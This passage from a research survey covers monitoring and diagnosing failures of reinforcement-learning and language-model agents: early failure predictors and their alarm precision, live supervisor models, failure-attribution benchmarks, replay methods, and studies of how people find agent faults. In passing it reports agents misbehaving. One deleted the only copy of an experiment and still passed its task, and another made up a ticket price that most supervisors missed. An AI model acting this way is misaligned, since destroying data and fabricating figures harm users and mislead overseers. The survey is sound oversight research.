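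They then tested several monitors on repeated attempts at the same task, including published systems and probes on activations. Early in a run, the AUROC within a task was generally between 0.50 and 0.55. It improved later in some collections, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns in one, but stayed near 0.50 in another. Failures were also harder to predict for more capable agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 for the weakest to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a monitor developed on one generation of agents may be less useful for the next.

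Replaying recorded runs under a fixed budget of text showed how good a monitor would have to be to increase the number of tasks solved. Stopping runs early increased that number only if the monitor's AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 with a large budget, or about 0.93 with a smaller one. In another collection of runs, even perfect predictions didn't help until the budget was much larger. Choosing which tasks to attempt first was far more effective. With one small budget, the agent solved 162 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

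The figure of 0.84 applies to saving text, where a missed failure wastes some computing, so it isn't a general standard for monitors. If a failure means a robot falls down a staircase, a much weaker signal could justify stopping to check.

It is unclear how far this criticism applies to Ruan and colleagues' probes. They tested each probe on tasks that were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised the outcomes, but its predictions could still depend on how hard a task looks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suspect that early signals of this kind reflect difficulty. But they studied different tasks and mostly larger models, and Ruan and colleagues don't report how well their probes distinguish between attempts at the same task. The monitor would reduce the amount of text generated either way, but it might do so by stopping hard tasks instead of bad attempts.

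*SAFE*'s simulated robot results combine tasks with different failure rates, so a predictor could score well on them partly by recognising the task. Its real-robot experiment had 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each task, so recognising the task alone could not have produced a good score there.

### Confidence that arrives at the end

A language-model agent can also state how confident it is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step while researching difficult questions on the web. At the last step, low confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, the average AUROC was at most 0.60 for stated confidence and for every measure based on the probabilities of the model's words. After 90% of a run, all these averages were still below 0.70.

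Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it twice changed what it was searching for, then rose to 95% after it found the right man. Its early confidence levels were for searches it later abandoned.

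Changes of direction were common. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence had almost no relationship with whether the final answer was correct until the last change, after which the relationship grew steadily stronger. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the steps after the last change are also the closest to the end of the run, when an agent has more evidence whatever path it took.

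A comparison with programming tasks also supports this explanation. In those tasks, a command can change files and make it hard to start again, and agents changed direction less often. Halfway through, the AUROC for three models was between 0.66 and 0.78. If the explanation is right, a physical robot's signals may also be informative earlier, since a robot can't undo its movements as easily as an agent can undo a search.

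Confidence was also much too high. Halfway through the research tasks, it averaged 77%, although only 31% of runs succeeded. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but it makes any fixed threshold risky. At the halfway point, an alarm at every confidence below 90% would have caught 96% of failures, but only 64% of those alarms would have been right, barely more than the 62% of all runs that failed. At the end of a run, the same rule caught 76% of failures, and 88% of its alarms were right.

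### How many alarms are right

Most agents in these experiments failed often. An agent that people rely on should fail rarely, and then, as with STARLA's rules for cart-pole, most alarms can be false. Suppose the delivery robot fails on 2% of trips, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of successful trips. In 10,000 trips there are 200 failures, of which the monitor catches 180. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 successful trips. The share of alarms that are right is

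$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 27\%.$$

If the robot failed on 20% of trips, 82% of the same monitor's alarms would be right. At a 2% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for half the alarms to be right. Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to calculate the minimum share of VLA-TuG's alarms that are right from its two guaranteed rates. The minimum was between 58% and 71%, but it depends on how often the robots in their data failed, so an operator whose robot fails less often would have to recalculate it.

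A 27% rate of correct alarms may be acceptable, depending on what happens after each alarm. If the operator only glances at a camera, about 13 alarms in every 200 trips are easy to handle. If each alarm cancels the delivery, the monitor stops 180 trips that would have failed but also 490 that would have succeeded.

A gentler response can also do harm. Suppose it rescues a share $r$ of the failing runs it interrupts and spoils a share $d$ of the successful ones. The number of successful runs rises only if $180r > 490d$. A response that rescues half of the failing runs must therefore spoil fewer than about 18% of the successful ones.

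Some evidence suggests that acting on predicted failures can make an agent less successful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Vasudev and co-authors in which a model that predicted failures well on recorded runs could lower the success rate when its predictions triggered interventions, because the interventions disrupted runs that would have succeeded. In their own replay experiment, adding a monitor to a good method of choosing tasks reduced the number of tasks solved by 0.6 to 4.2 on average, though differences that small could be due to chance.

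Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's confidence. In the first, they told the agent to stop and reconsider whenever its confidence dropped during a run. In the second, they let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers on all three sets of questions and for both models tested. Restarting suits web research, where a wrong answer can be thrown away, but it wouldn't help when a failure can't be undone, such as when a robot falls.

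### Alarms that name a type of failure

When nearly three out of four alarms are false, an operator needs a way to judge each one. The scores from SMARLA, *SAFE* and FIPER don't include a reason. With ReAP, the operator can at least see whether the alarm came from the current image or from the predicted result of the next movement.

VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp, a misplaced object or a lack of progress. On new simulated tasks, its first guess was up to 79% better than always naming the most common type. This is a relative gain, so its accuracy could still be low. The measure weights each type equally, so if all ten types occurred in the test, always naming the same one would score 10% and VLA-TuG at most about 18%. Its top three guesses were up to 44% better than always naming the three most common types, or about 43% instead of 30%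 on the same assumption. On new real-robot tasks, its first guess was only 8% better than always naming the most common type.

Podolinsky and colleagues suggest preparing for the most dangerous of the three guesses. They also show examples in which the robot paused after an alarm and a correction prevented the failure. In one, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom, and moving the wrist camera towards the mushroom led to a successful grasp. The corrections were designed by hand, and they didn't measure how often such corrections prevent or cause failures.

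It may be hard to get a monitor trained only to predict success or failure to identify the type of failure as well. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined this for language models solving mathematics problems. They distinguished wrong solutions that another attempt could have corrected from those in which one step had ruined an otherwise promising solution. For the larger of two models, a probe trained on final answers rated 47% of the first kind and 81% of the second as probably correct. A different probe on the same activations instead gave the ruined solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones. The score could therefore help to detect a wrong answer, but it could not reliably show whether the model should try again from where it was or go back to an earlier step.

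## Finding the step that caused a failure

After a run fails, an engineer usually wants to know which step to fix. A language-model agent may have taken 60 steps, most of them reasonable, and may have repaired some of its own mistakes. The engineer also has to decide what counts as the cause, because researchers use different definitions, which can identify different steps.

### Three candidates for the cause

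The delivery robot passed a charger at nine o'clock, accepted an extra parcel at ten, took the long route at eleven and then stopped with a flat battery. Suppose its instructions were to charge whenever the battery was below 60%, so passing the charger with a half-full battery was already a mistake. Suppose also that the robot chooses partly at random, and that an engineer can rerun the morning many times from each choice. The engineer changes that choice in some reruns and keeps it the same in others, and the robot makes all later choices itself.

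| Choice the engineer changes | Success with the change | Success when the robot repeats its choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine: charge the battery | 95% | 30% | 65 points |
| Ten: refuse the extra parcel | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Eleven: take the short route | 60% | 0% | 60 points |

The *first mistake* was passing the charger at nine. The *last point at which the run could be saved* was the junction at eleven, because the robot could not have delivered the parcel once it took the long route. The *step whose change most alters the outcome* was accepting the parcel at ten. Charging at nine has the highest success rate, but changing that step alters the outcome less, because the robot sometimes succeeds without charging by refusing the parcel at ten.

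An engineer retraining the robot might start with the first mistake, but an operator who wants to know when it is still worth stopping the robot needs to find the last point at which the run could be saved.

### Labels from people who read the log

The usual starting point for research on failure attribution is Who&When, the dataset from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with a correct action at step $t$. The step is a *decisive error* if

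$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0,$$

and the earliest decisive error counts as the cause. The definition assumes that the actions after step $t$ also change so that they are correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive in every run that correct actions could have saved, since nothing before it was wrong and everything after it is now right.

Three experts identified these steps by reading the logs and judging which mistake was decisive, without rerunning the agents. This took them about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best methods that used language models to predict the final labels got the agent right in 53.5% of runs but the step right in only 14.2%.

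The experts often chose a later step than the literal definition implies. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read 88 of the runs and record where the error that led to the failure first appeared. It appeared before the labelled step in 37 runs, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. The earlier errors were usually wrong assumptions in a plan, which the agents acted on at the labelled step. No person has systematically checked Claude's readings, but the researchers reviewed the 11 later cases by hand. In most of them, the agents had repaired the labelled error and failed because of another one.

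In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude such repaired errors. In each of 170 failed runs, they labelled the first failure from which the agent did not recover. They call this failure "unrecoverable", though the agent may have had a chance to fix it. The delivery robot never made up for the missed charge, so they would also label the failure at nine o'clock. On 30 runs that all three annotators labelled, agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

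The diagnostic system AgentRx writes checks for each run and applies them step by step. Some checks come from the rules of the task and the descriptions of the agent's tools, and others from what has happened so far in the run. Each check has a condition for when it applies and a test. For example, when an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, one check counted the options in the shop's data and found a different number. The system logs every violation with its evidence, and a language model uses the log to judge which step caused the failure.

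| Failed runs | Right step, model without the log | Right step, best AgentRx setting |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier datasets | 51.9% | 61.5% |

These figures slightly overstate AgentRx's performance, because Barke and colleagues tried several settings and the table shows the best for each group. For cloud incidents, the best setting used a checklist of failure types and no log. The cloud incident runs also had a median of only three steps, which explains the high scores.

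A genuine violation can also mislead the model. In one run, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the file. The model instead attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the real error.

### What follows a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. They labelled a step as an error only if it met three conditions:

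- The agent made a decision that changed something, and did not merely read information.
- The decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time.
- It led the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Taken literally, the last condition would make recovery impossible, but Rahman and colleagues count runs that recovered. In practice, the condition seems to mean that the step took the task in the wrong direction, which is how they worded it for the language models they tested. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (a kappa of 0.77) and on which mistaken step came first (0.73).

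After a first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. They recovered in 72% of software runs, where a failing test often exposes an error, but in only 19% of terminal runs. Within each group, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that did not (18% versus 16% in terminal runs).

Errors also clustered strongly. In software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one, a 13.7-fold difference. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%, a 10.9-fold difference. Rahman and colleagues interpret this as errors spreading from one step to the next.

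That probably explains some of the clustering, but the ratios alone don't show it. Suppose agents make errors at random on half the steps in one run out of ten, and never in the other runs. The next step would then be wrong 50% of the time after a wrong step and 2.6% of the time after a correct one, a 19-fold difference, even though no error caused another. Better evidence comes from language models that classified each mistake as new or as a consequence of an earlier one. The share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, although two models' classifications agreed only moderately.

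Annotators could not identify a single first mistake in about 43% of the failed runs, so there may be no good answer to which step caused those failures. Some successful runs also contained serious errors, which an engineer who investigates only failed runs would miss. For example, one agent deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space and still passed its task.

### A small model trained to find mistakes

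Rahman and colleagues turned 1,423 of the runs into a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six large language models to find the first mistake in each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on failed software runs, finding the first mistake in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on failed terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models were often close to the right step. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in nearly half the software runs, which could still save an engineer a lot of reading. Newer models have since replaced these six and may do better.

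They also trained a much smaller model, Scout, to label every step as correct or wrong. They trained it first on written analyses that matched the human labels, and then with reinforcement learning. For a failed run, the reward was the share of correct steps that Scout labeled correct, multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it labeled wrong. Labeling every step correct would make this reward zero, as it would with the similar product used to score monitors of written reasoning. Scout also got a smaller reward for judging correctly whether a run contained any mistake.

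Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large models, and the skill carried over to biological tasks, which were not in its training data. It could also choose the most promising of several attempts at a task. On 89 terminal tasks, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt and 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices. The lead over Gemini is about five tasks. Choosing a good run is also easier than finding the bad step in a failed one, so these gains are only indirect evidence that Scout finds the right step.

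### The last-step shortcut

A high score on labelled runs can come from how people assigned the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always picks the last step as the cause of failure. On three groups of customer-service runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time and beat every other method they tested on those runs, including GPT-4o.

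Most of these failures were *omissions*, in which the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have completed the task. No step had made the goal unreachable, so the benchmark's label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failures by replay and found that only 11.1% contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In those failures, naming the last step as the cause worked little better than guessing.

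The criticism applies much less to other benchmarks. On Who&When, the best rule based only on position was right 12% of the time for hand-built teams of agents and 16% for automatically generated ones. Published methods have reached 28% and 52%, so they must be using information in the runs other than position. Even so, the best result for the hand-built teams in the original Who&When experiments was 8.8%, below the score for always naming the last step. Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the score of the best position rule from every method's accuracy. This is easy and should be routine, but it can't correct labels that reflect a convention for choosing which step to blame.

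### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the agent

Replay avoids such labels by changing the agent's action at a step, keeping the situation the same, and observing whether the agent then succeeds. A counterfactual state changes the situation instead. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to score 13 language models on 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop, where agents had to issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records.

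The model being tested reads a failed run and names a step $t$ and one replacement action $a'$. The simulator returns to its exact state before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent continues alone. As a placebo, the simulator also returns to the same state and repeats the agent's own action $a_t$. If $S(t,a)$ is the share of reruns that succeed when the agent takes action $a$ at step $t$, then

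$$\text{score} = S(t,a') - S(t,a_t),$$

with five reruns of each kind. This is the last column of the delivery robot's table. The placebo matters because agents succeeded in 27.7% of reruns from a randomly chosen step even when they repeated their original action there.

The score can depend heavily on which correction a model chooses. In one refund case, nine models chose to rewrite the email at step 43, and their corrections scored 60 or 80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42 and scored −60, because none of its five reruns succeeded, compared with three of the five placebo reruns. With only five reruns of each kind, the score for any single case is rough.

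Grok 4.7 had the highest average, 51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. The ranking is very uncertain, since none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 points, but it scored 47.4 when it could reason for longer, which was enough for fourth place. Every model failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures, perhaps because some runs needed more than one correction.

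The last-step shortcut failed here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. (They describe the 67–96% figures as a finding about existing benchmarks, which is too broad, since those figures come from Naagarajan and Streif's own labelled runs.)

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the model found where the failure began. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount could each fix this refund, but an engineer who wants to prevent the same error in later refunds needs to know about step 5.

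*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a related method that lets the same agent choose again at one step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, without needing a proposed correction. When several steps interact, the method uses Shapley values to divide the credit among them. So far, the evidence for it comes only from artificial examples with known causes.

### Diagnosing afterwards and intervening in time

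Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. The supervisor saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it happened, and could replace one action per run. It was not told whether the run would fail. They added 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention, and each intervention lowered the score by 5 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest supervisor. On the same 62 failing runs, it scored 45.2 points for diagnosis and 30.6 for supervision before the penalty for intervening, a statistically significant difference. As a supervisor, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. In 40% of the failing runs, it intervened before the step it later identified in its diagnosis. The other three models tested in both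 roles showed no clear difference between them, so this may be a weakness of one model rather than a general rule. It is still a good reason to test a supervisor on live runs instead of choosing the model that writes the best diagnoses.

The two best supervisors were Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with freely available weights. All five supervisors intervened in nearly every failing run and in one to eight of the 25 successful ones. But 71% of the runs were going to fail, so most interventions were worthwhile. As with early failure predictors, a supervisor of a more reliable agent would have far more chances to interrupt a good run.

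### When the policy is not at fault

So far, the failures have come from the agent's own choices. *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) considers agents whose policy chooses a sensible action that is then carried out incorrectly. Suppose the delivery robot's policy chooses "left" but a damaged motor turns it right. The policy treats the robot's new position as normal and keeps choosing actions from there. A log of positions would show the robot entering the short route, so an engineer could easily blame the policy.

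Their definition of the problem uses the policy $\pi$, a simulator $\chi$ of normal behaviour and a sequence of observations. A function gives a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the observations would be if the agent had followed $\pi$ and the world had behaved like $\chi$. If the score is at or below a threshold $T$, a diagnosis is needed. With a *weak fault model*, the engineer knows only how each part normally works and can conclude that the left turn is faulty. A *strong fault model* also describes how parts fail, so the diagnosis could be that "left" now produces "right".

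Finding the step that caused a failure is easiest when nothing is random and every state is visible, since the engineer can compare each observed state with the simulator's prediction. It is much harder if the policy chooses actions at random, a motor fails only when it is hot, or part of the log is missing. Natan and colleagues provide faulty runs in seven standard environments for testing diagnostic methods, but do not test any. All their faults replace the chosen action with another, so the benchmark doesn't cover broken sensors.

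*When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (2026) presents a method for finding faulty sensors on a walking robot. The method builds a readable surrogate that splits each movement into contributions from individual sensors, then looks for the sensor behind any abnormal corrections. It repairs that sensor's reading before passing it to the unchanged policy. The tests assume that a fault is present, so they don't show how often the method would flag a healthy sensor as faulty.

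Faults can also enter during training, when the simulator and the learning program exchange data. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents often kept learning despite corrupted values. A threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten unless every value was corrupted. Comparing records of each step from both programs revealed every fault that crossed between them and where it occurred.

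Language-model agents have similar problems. Wang and colleagues found in the Who&When logs that 26 of the 58 runs by hand-built agent teams had crashed because of the model provider's content filter. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed one of the agents in all 25 runs, and in 21 they blamed a different agent from the one whose request crashed.

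### Where replay is not possible

Replay depends on restoring everything that affects what happens next. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a simulated task whose tools sometimes failed at random. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail, so reruns often differed from the original run. They differed in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

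The five copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, so only comparing them with the original run revealed the problem. Saving the missing position removed all the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want every replay study to report how closely an unedited rerun matches the original. Canale and Soulis come close to this, because their simulator checks that every observation before the chosen step is identical.

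Many real actions can't be reversed. A simulated shop can undo a refund by resetting its records, but a real customer has already received the money, and an agent restored to an earlier step might pay again. An engineer could instead correct the agent's history without changing anything else. This tests how the agent responds to what it reads, but it can create situations that would never normally arise, such as a history that reports a successful download when the file is missing. The provider of a commercial language model may also change it between the failure and the rerun.

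The evidence so far comes mostly from failures that are unusually easy to replay. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, including the 88 from Who&When, and in 92 of them no action affected a shared or outside system. Even in these runs, they judged that returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the agent would probably have repeated the error.

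For a physical robot, the engineer can usually only recreate the conditions or use a simulator. If the delivery robot fell on ice that has since melted, putting it back at the junction will not reproduce the fall, and a simulator will do so only if it includes the ice.

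## Whether explanations help people anticipate an agent's errors

An engineer can spend a day studying one failed run, but an operator watching a delivery robot has a few seconds to decide whether to let it carry on. An explanation helps the operator only if it improves that decision, and the only way to find out is to test it on people.

### Four outcomes that studies measure

Suppose the robot that wrongly puts the risk of a fall at 2% displays the message "short route: saves 4 steps, low risk of falling". Researchers could measure four different effects on the operator:

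- Satisfaction: the operator finds the message clear and helpful.
- Prediction: the operator correctly expects the robot to take the short route again tomorrow.
- Fault finding: the operator realises that the 2% estimate is wrong.
- Appropriate reliance: the operator lets the robot continue when the ledge is dry and stops it when the ledge is icy.

Satisfaction is the easiest to measure because it takes only a questionnaire, but users would find the message just as satisfying if the risk were 30%. Being able to predict the robot's behavior doesn't guarantee that an operator can find its faults either. An operator can know that the robot always takes the short route without knowing that this is a mistake, or know that the estimate is wrong without knowing on which days the error matters.

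Reliance needs two numbers. Let $p$ be the share of trips on which the robot is about to fail, $m$ the share of those that the operator wrongly allows, and $f$ the share of good trips that the operator wrongly stops. The operator is right on this share of trips:

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-m) + (1-p)(1-f)$$

If the robot fails on 2% of trips, an operator who never intervenes is right 98% of the time but misses every failure. An operator who catches half the failures and stops 3% of the good trips is right about 96% of the time, but is far more useful if falls are expensive. *Overreliance* means accepting an agent's action or result when it is wrong, so it corresponds to $m$. Reporting only accuracy can hide it.

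### Understanding an agent without predicting it

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, measured people's general understanding of an agent separately from their ability to predict its next action. They built a simple strategy game in which each decision required the agent to attack an object in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies were damaged. The 124 participants had no training in AI. One group saw only the game and the score. The others also saw saliency maps, bars showing the agent's action values split by type of reward, or both.

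Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and Anderson and colleagues scored these descriptions. People who had seen both explanations, the bars and the maps, scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People who had seen only one did not score significantly higher than those who had seen neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen the bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

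Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a real fault in the agent. It expected heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it was attacking an enemy. During training, it had sometimes attacked allies at random to explore, and its estimates still included those attacks after the exploration had stopped. Roughly half the participants saw the bars, so if the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from that group is about 1 in 256. But most of the people who saw the bars did not mention the fault.

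The explanations did not reliably improve prediction, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. On three of them, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. In one, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health. Control participants could guess this from a simple rule, while some of those with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account. When the agent made a seemingly counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

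The group with both explanations also had more to read, and it ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though the limit was at least eight minutes per decision. A person can learn true things about an agent and still get worse at predicting some of its actions, although the studies of causal chains and of RACCER's counterfactuals had better results for prediction.

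### Identifying the flawed agent

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) noted how hard such predictions had proved and asked people to find a fault instead. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders, in which the player moves a ship and shoots at approaching aliens. The agents scored about equally well, but the researchers had masked the ship in one agent's input.

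Sixty people watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and what it could not see. They then studied ten explanations for each agent. Each explanation showed a game screen, a counterfactual state in which the agent would supposedly have acted differently, and highlights of the differences between the two. For half the participants, an image generator produced the counterfactual states. The other half saw real screens, chosen from 25 million because they most resembled the original among those where the agent had taken a different action.

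| What participants identified | Before the explanations | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (generated screens) | 57% | 90% |
| What it could not see (generated screens) | 0% | 60% |
| Flawed agent (real screens) | 63% | 47% |
| What it could not see (real screens) | 0% | 17% |

The fall from 63% to 47% was not statistically significant, and random guessing would identify both the agent and its blind spot 12.5% of the time. The real screens therefore helped little or not at all. Yet all 60 participants, including the 30 who had seen real screens, said the explanations were useful. This is strong evidence against using satisfaction as a substitute for the other outcomes.

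The generated screens probably worked because they differed little from the original. For the flawed agent, the ship never moved in them, and a person who looked at ten examples could notice this. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, including the ship's position.

The generated screens may not have been faithful to the agent. When Huber and colleagues tested this method on other agents, most of its screens did not produce the requested action. Olson and colleagues' participants may therefore have found a real flaw with the help of pictures that often misrepresented what would make the agent act differently. An operator who used one of these pictures to predict a particular action could easily be wrong.

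### Working out why a run failed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could diagnose a failure they had already watched. The agents had learned to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a small simulated world. The researchers then moved, removed or blocked an object, and the agents failed.

A *world model* is a network that predicts how the world will change after an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second network on the same records in reverse order, so that it predicts the scene that came before an outcome. If a user wanted the agent to pick up an ingredient, the world model would predict the result of that action, and the reverse model would generate an earlier scene that could have led to it. The user could then compare this scene with the real one and see, for instance, that a table is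 missing.

All 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots of each failure. About half also saw a generated scene beside each snapshot. Participants had to choose the correct cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Those with generated scenes were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and took about as long. The hardest case was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need. It was identified by 27% of participants with generated scenes and 3% of those without.

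Participants who saw the generated scenes also reported more satisfaction and more trust. More trust in the agents was not warranted, because Singh and colleagues had trained each one in a single fixed arrangement so that it would fail when anything changed. But the trust questionnaire included the statement "I am wary of the tool", so some participants may have been rating the error reports instead of the agent, in which case their higher trust would have been reasonable.

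The generated scenes show what usually came before an outcome in the agent's experience. Singh and colleagues do not report checking that the agent would take the preferred action in those scenes. The study also leaves open whether people who had diagnosed one failure could predict the next one.

### Giving the reviewer a procedure

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) compared two groups that saw the same explanation and differed only in the procedure for using it. The agent played Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes and attack the other player's bases. To choose a move, the agent builds a search tree. One network predicts the state that would follow each pair of moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from there.

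The explanation was a picture of part of this tree. It contained ten faults taken from errors the agent made naturally, some exaggerated to make them easier to notice. In one, the agent predicted that a single building would produce two troops in a round, which the rules don't allow.

The 65 participants had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games but no training in AI. Thirty-two of them examined the tree however they liked. The other 33 followed an After-Action Review for AI, which adapts a debriefing method from the US Army:

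1. A facilitator defines the domain and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. For each decision, the facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen.
4. The reviewer identifies what did happen.
5. The reviewer describes why it happened.
6. The reviewer writes down what they learned from that decision.
7. After the last decision, the reviewer writes down what they learned overall.

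People who followed the review found 23.3% of the faults on average, compared with 8.0% for the others. They reported about twice as many problems, and a larger share of their reports matched real faults (17.9% compared with 11.6%), so they weren't just guessing more. Khanna and colleagues describe them as almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of faults they found was about three times as large.

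Even with the review, people missed more than three quarters of the faults. They had a 30-to-40-minute tutorial and could spend up to 40 minutes on each of just two decisions. They also knew that the agent would lose the game and that their task was to find problems. The experiment can't show which part of the procedure helped, because the review group answered more questions about each decision, had to finish one branch of the tree before starting another, and could label the problems they found.

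Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, used a version of the same review to help people compare agents. Ten participants ranked six deliberately altered players of a game similar to noughts and crosses. The participants did well overall, but agents with similar abilities were harder to tell apart and required more detailed explanations. The study had no comparison group.

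### Turning a suspicion into a test

Experts can use search trees to find faults that nobody deliberately introduced. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021), five of the developers and designers of a Tug-of-War agent spent about four hours examining its trees. They focused on games it had lost and moments just before its estimated chance of winning dropped. They found several impossible predictions, including a damaged base that regained health. A script then found the same error in four of six lost games, just before the end.

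The team had built the agent and still warned that searching without guidance could be like looking for a needle in a haystack. A follow-up by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, therefore lets people write rules that a computer checks against every prediction in the trees. If $h$ is a base's health in one predicted state and $h'$ its health in the next, the computer can flag every case where

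$$h' > h.$$

Another kind of rule uses symmetry. If the top and bottom lanes are swapped, the agent's predictions for them should swap too. Similar rules for the delivery robot might be that its predicted battery charge never rises while it is away from a charger, and that mirroring the building also mirrors its route.

In one lost game, the enemy's top base regained a noticeable amount of health in 26,540 of 103,520 predicted steps. The agent still won 80% to 90% of its games against other agents. A rule that bases cannot regain health can prove such predictions wrong, but someone still has to check whether the errors change what the agent does.

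Seven graduate students who had taken a reinforcement learning course but did not know the game tried the system. After a half-hour tutorial, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. Of these, 98 were sound, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong. The researchers judged about two thirds of the usable rules to be original rather than adapted from the examples they had supplied. The study had no comparison group. The method also requires an agent that plans using states people can read. A policy that maps camera images directly to motor commands produces no predicted states to check.

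### Reviewing a language-model agent's work

Language-model agents usually provide a log of their plans and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how well people can find errors in such logs. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some knowledge of agents.

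In the first, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate, which only three participants noticed.

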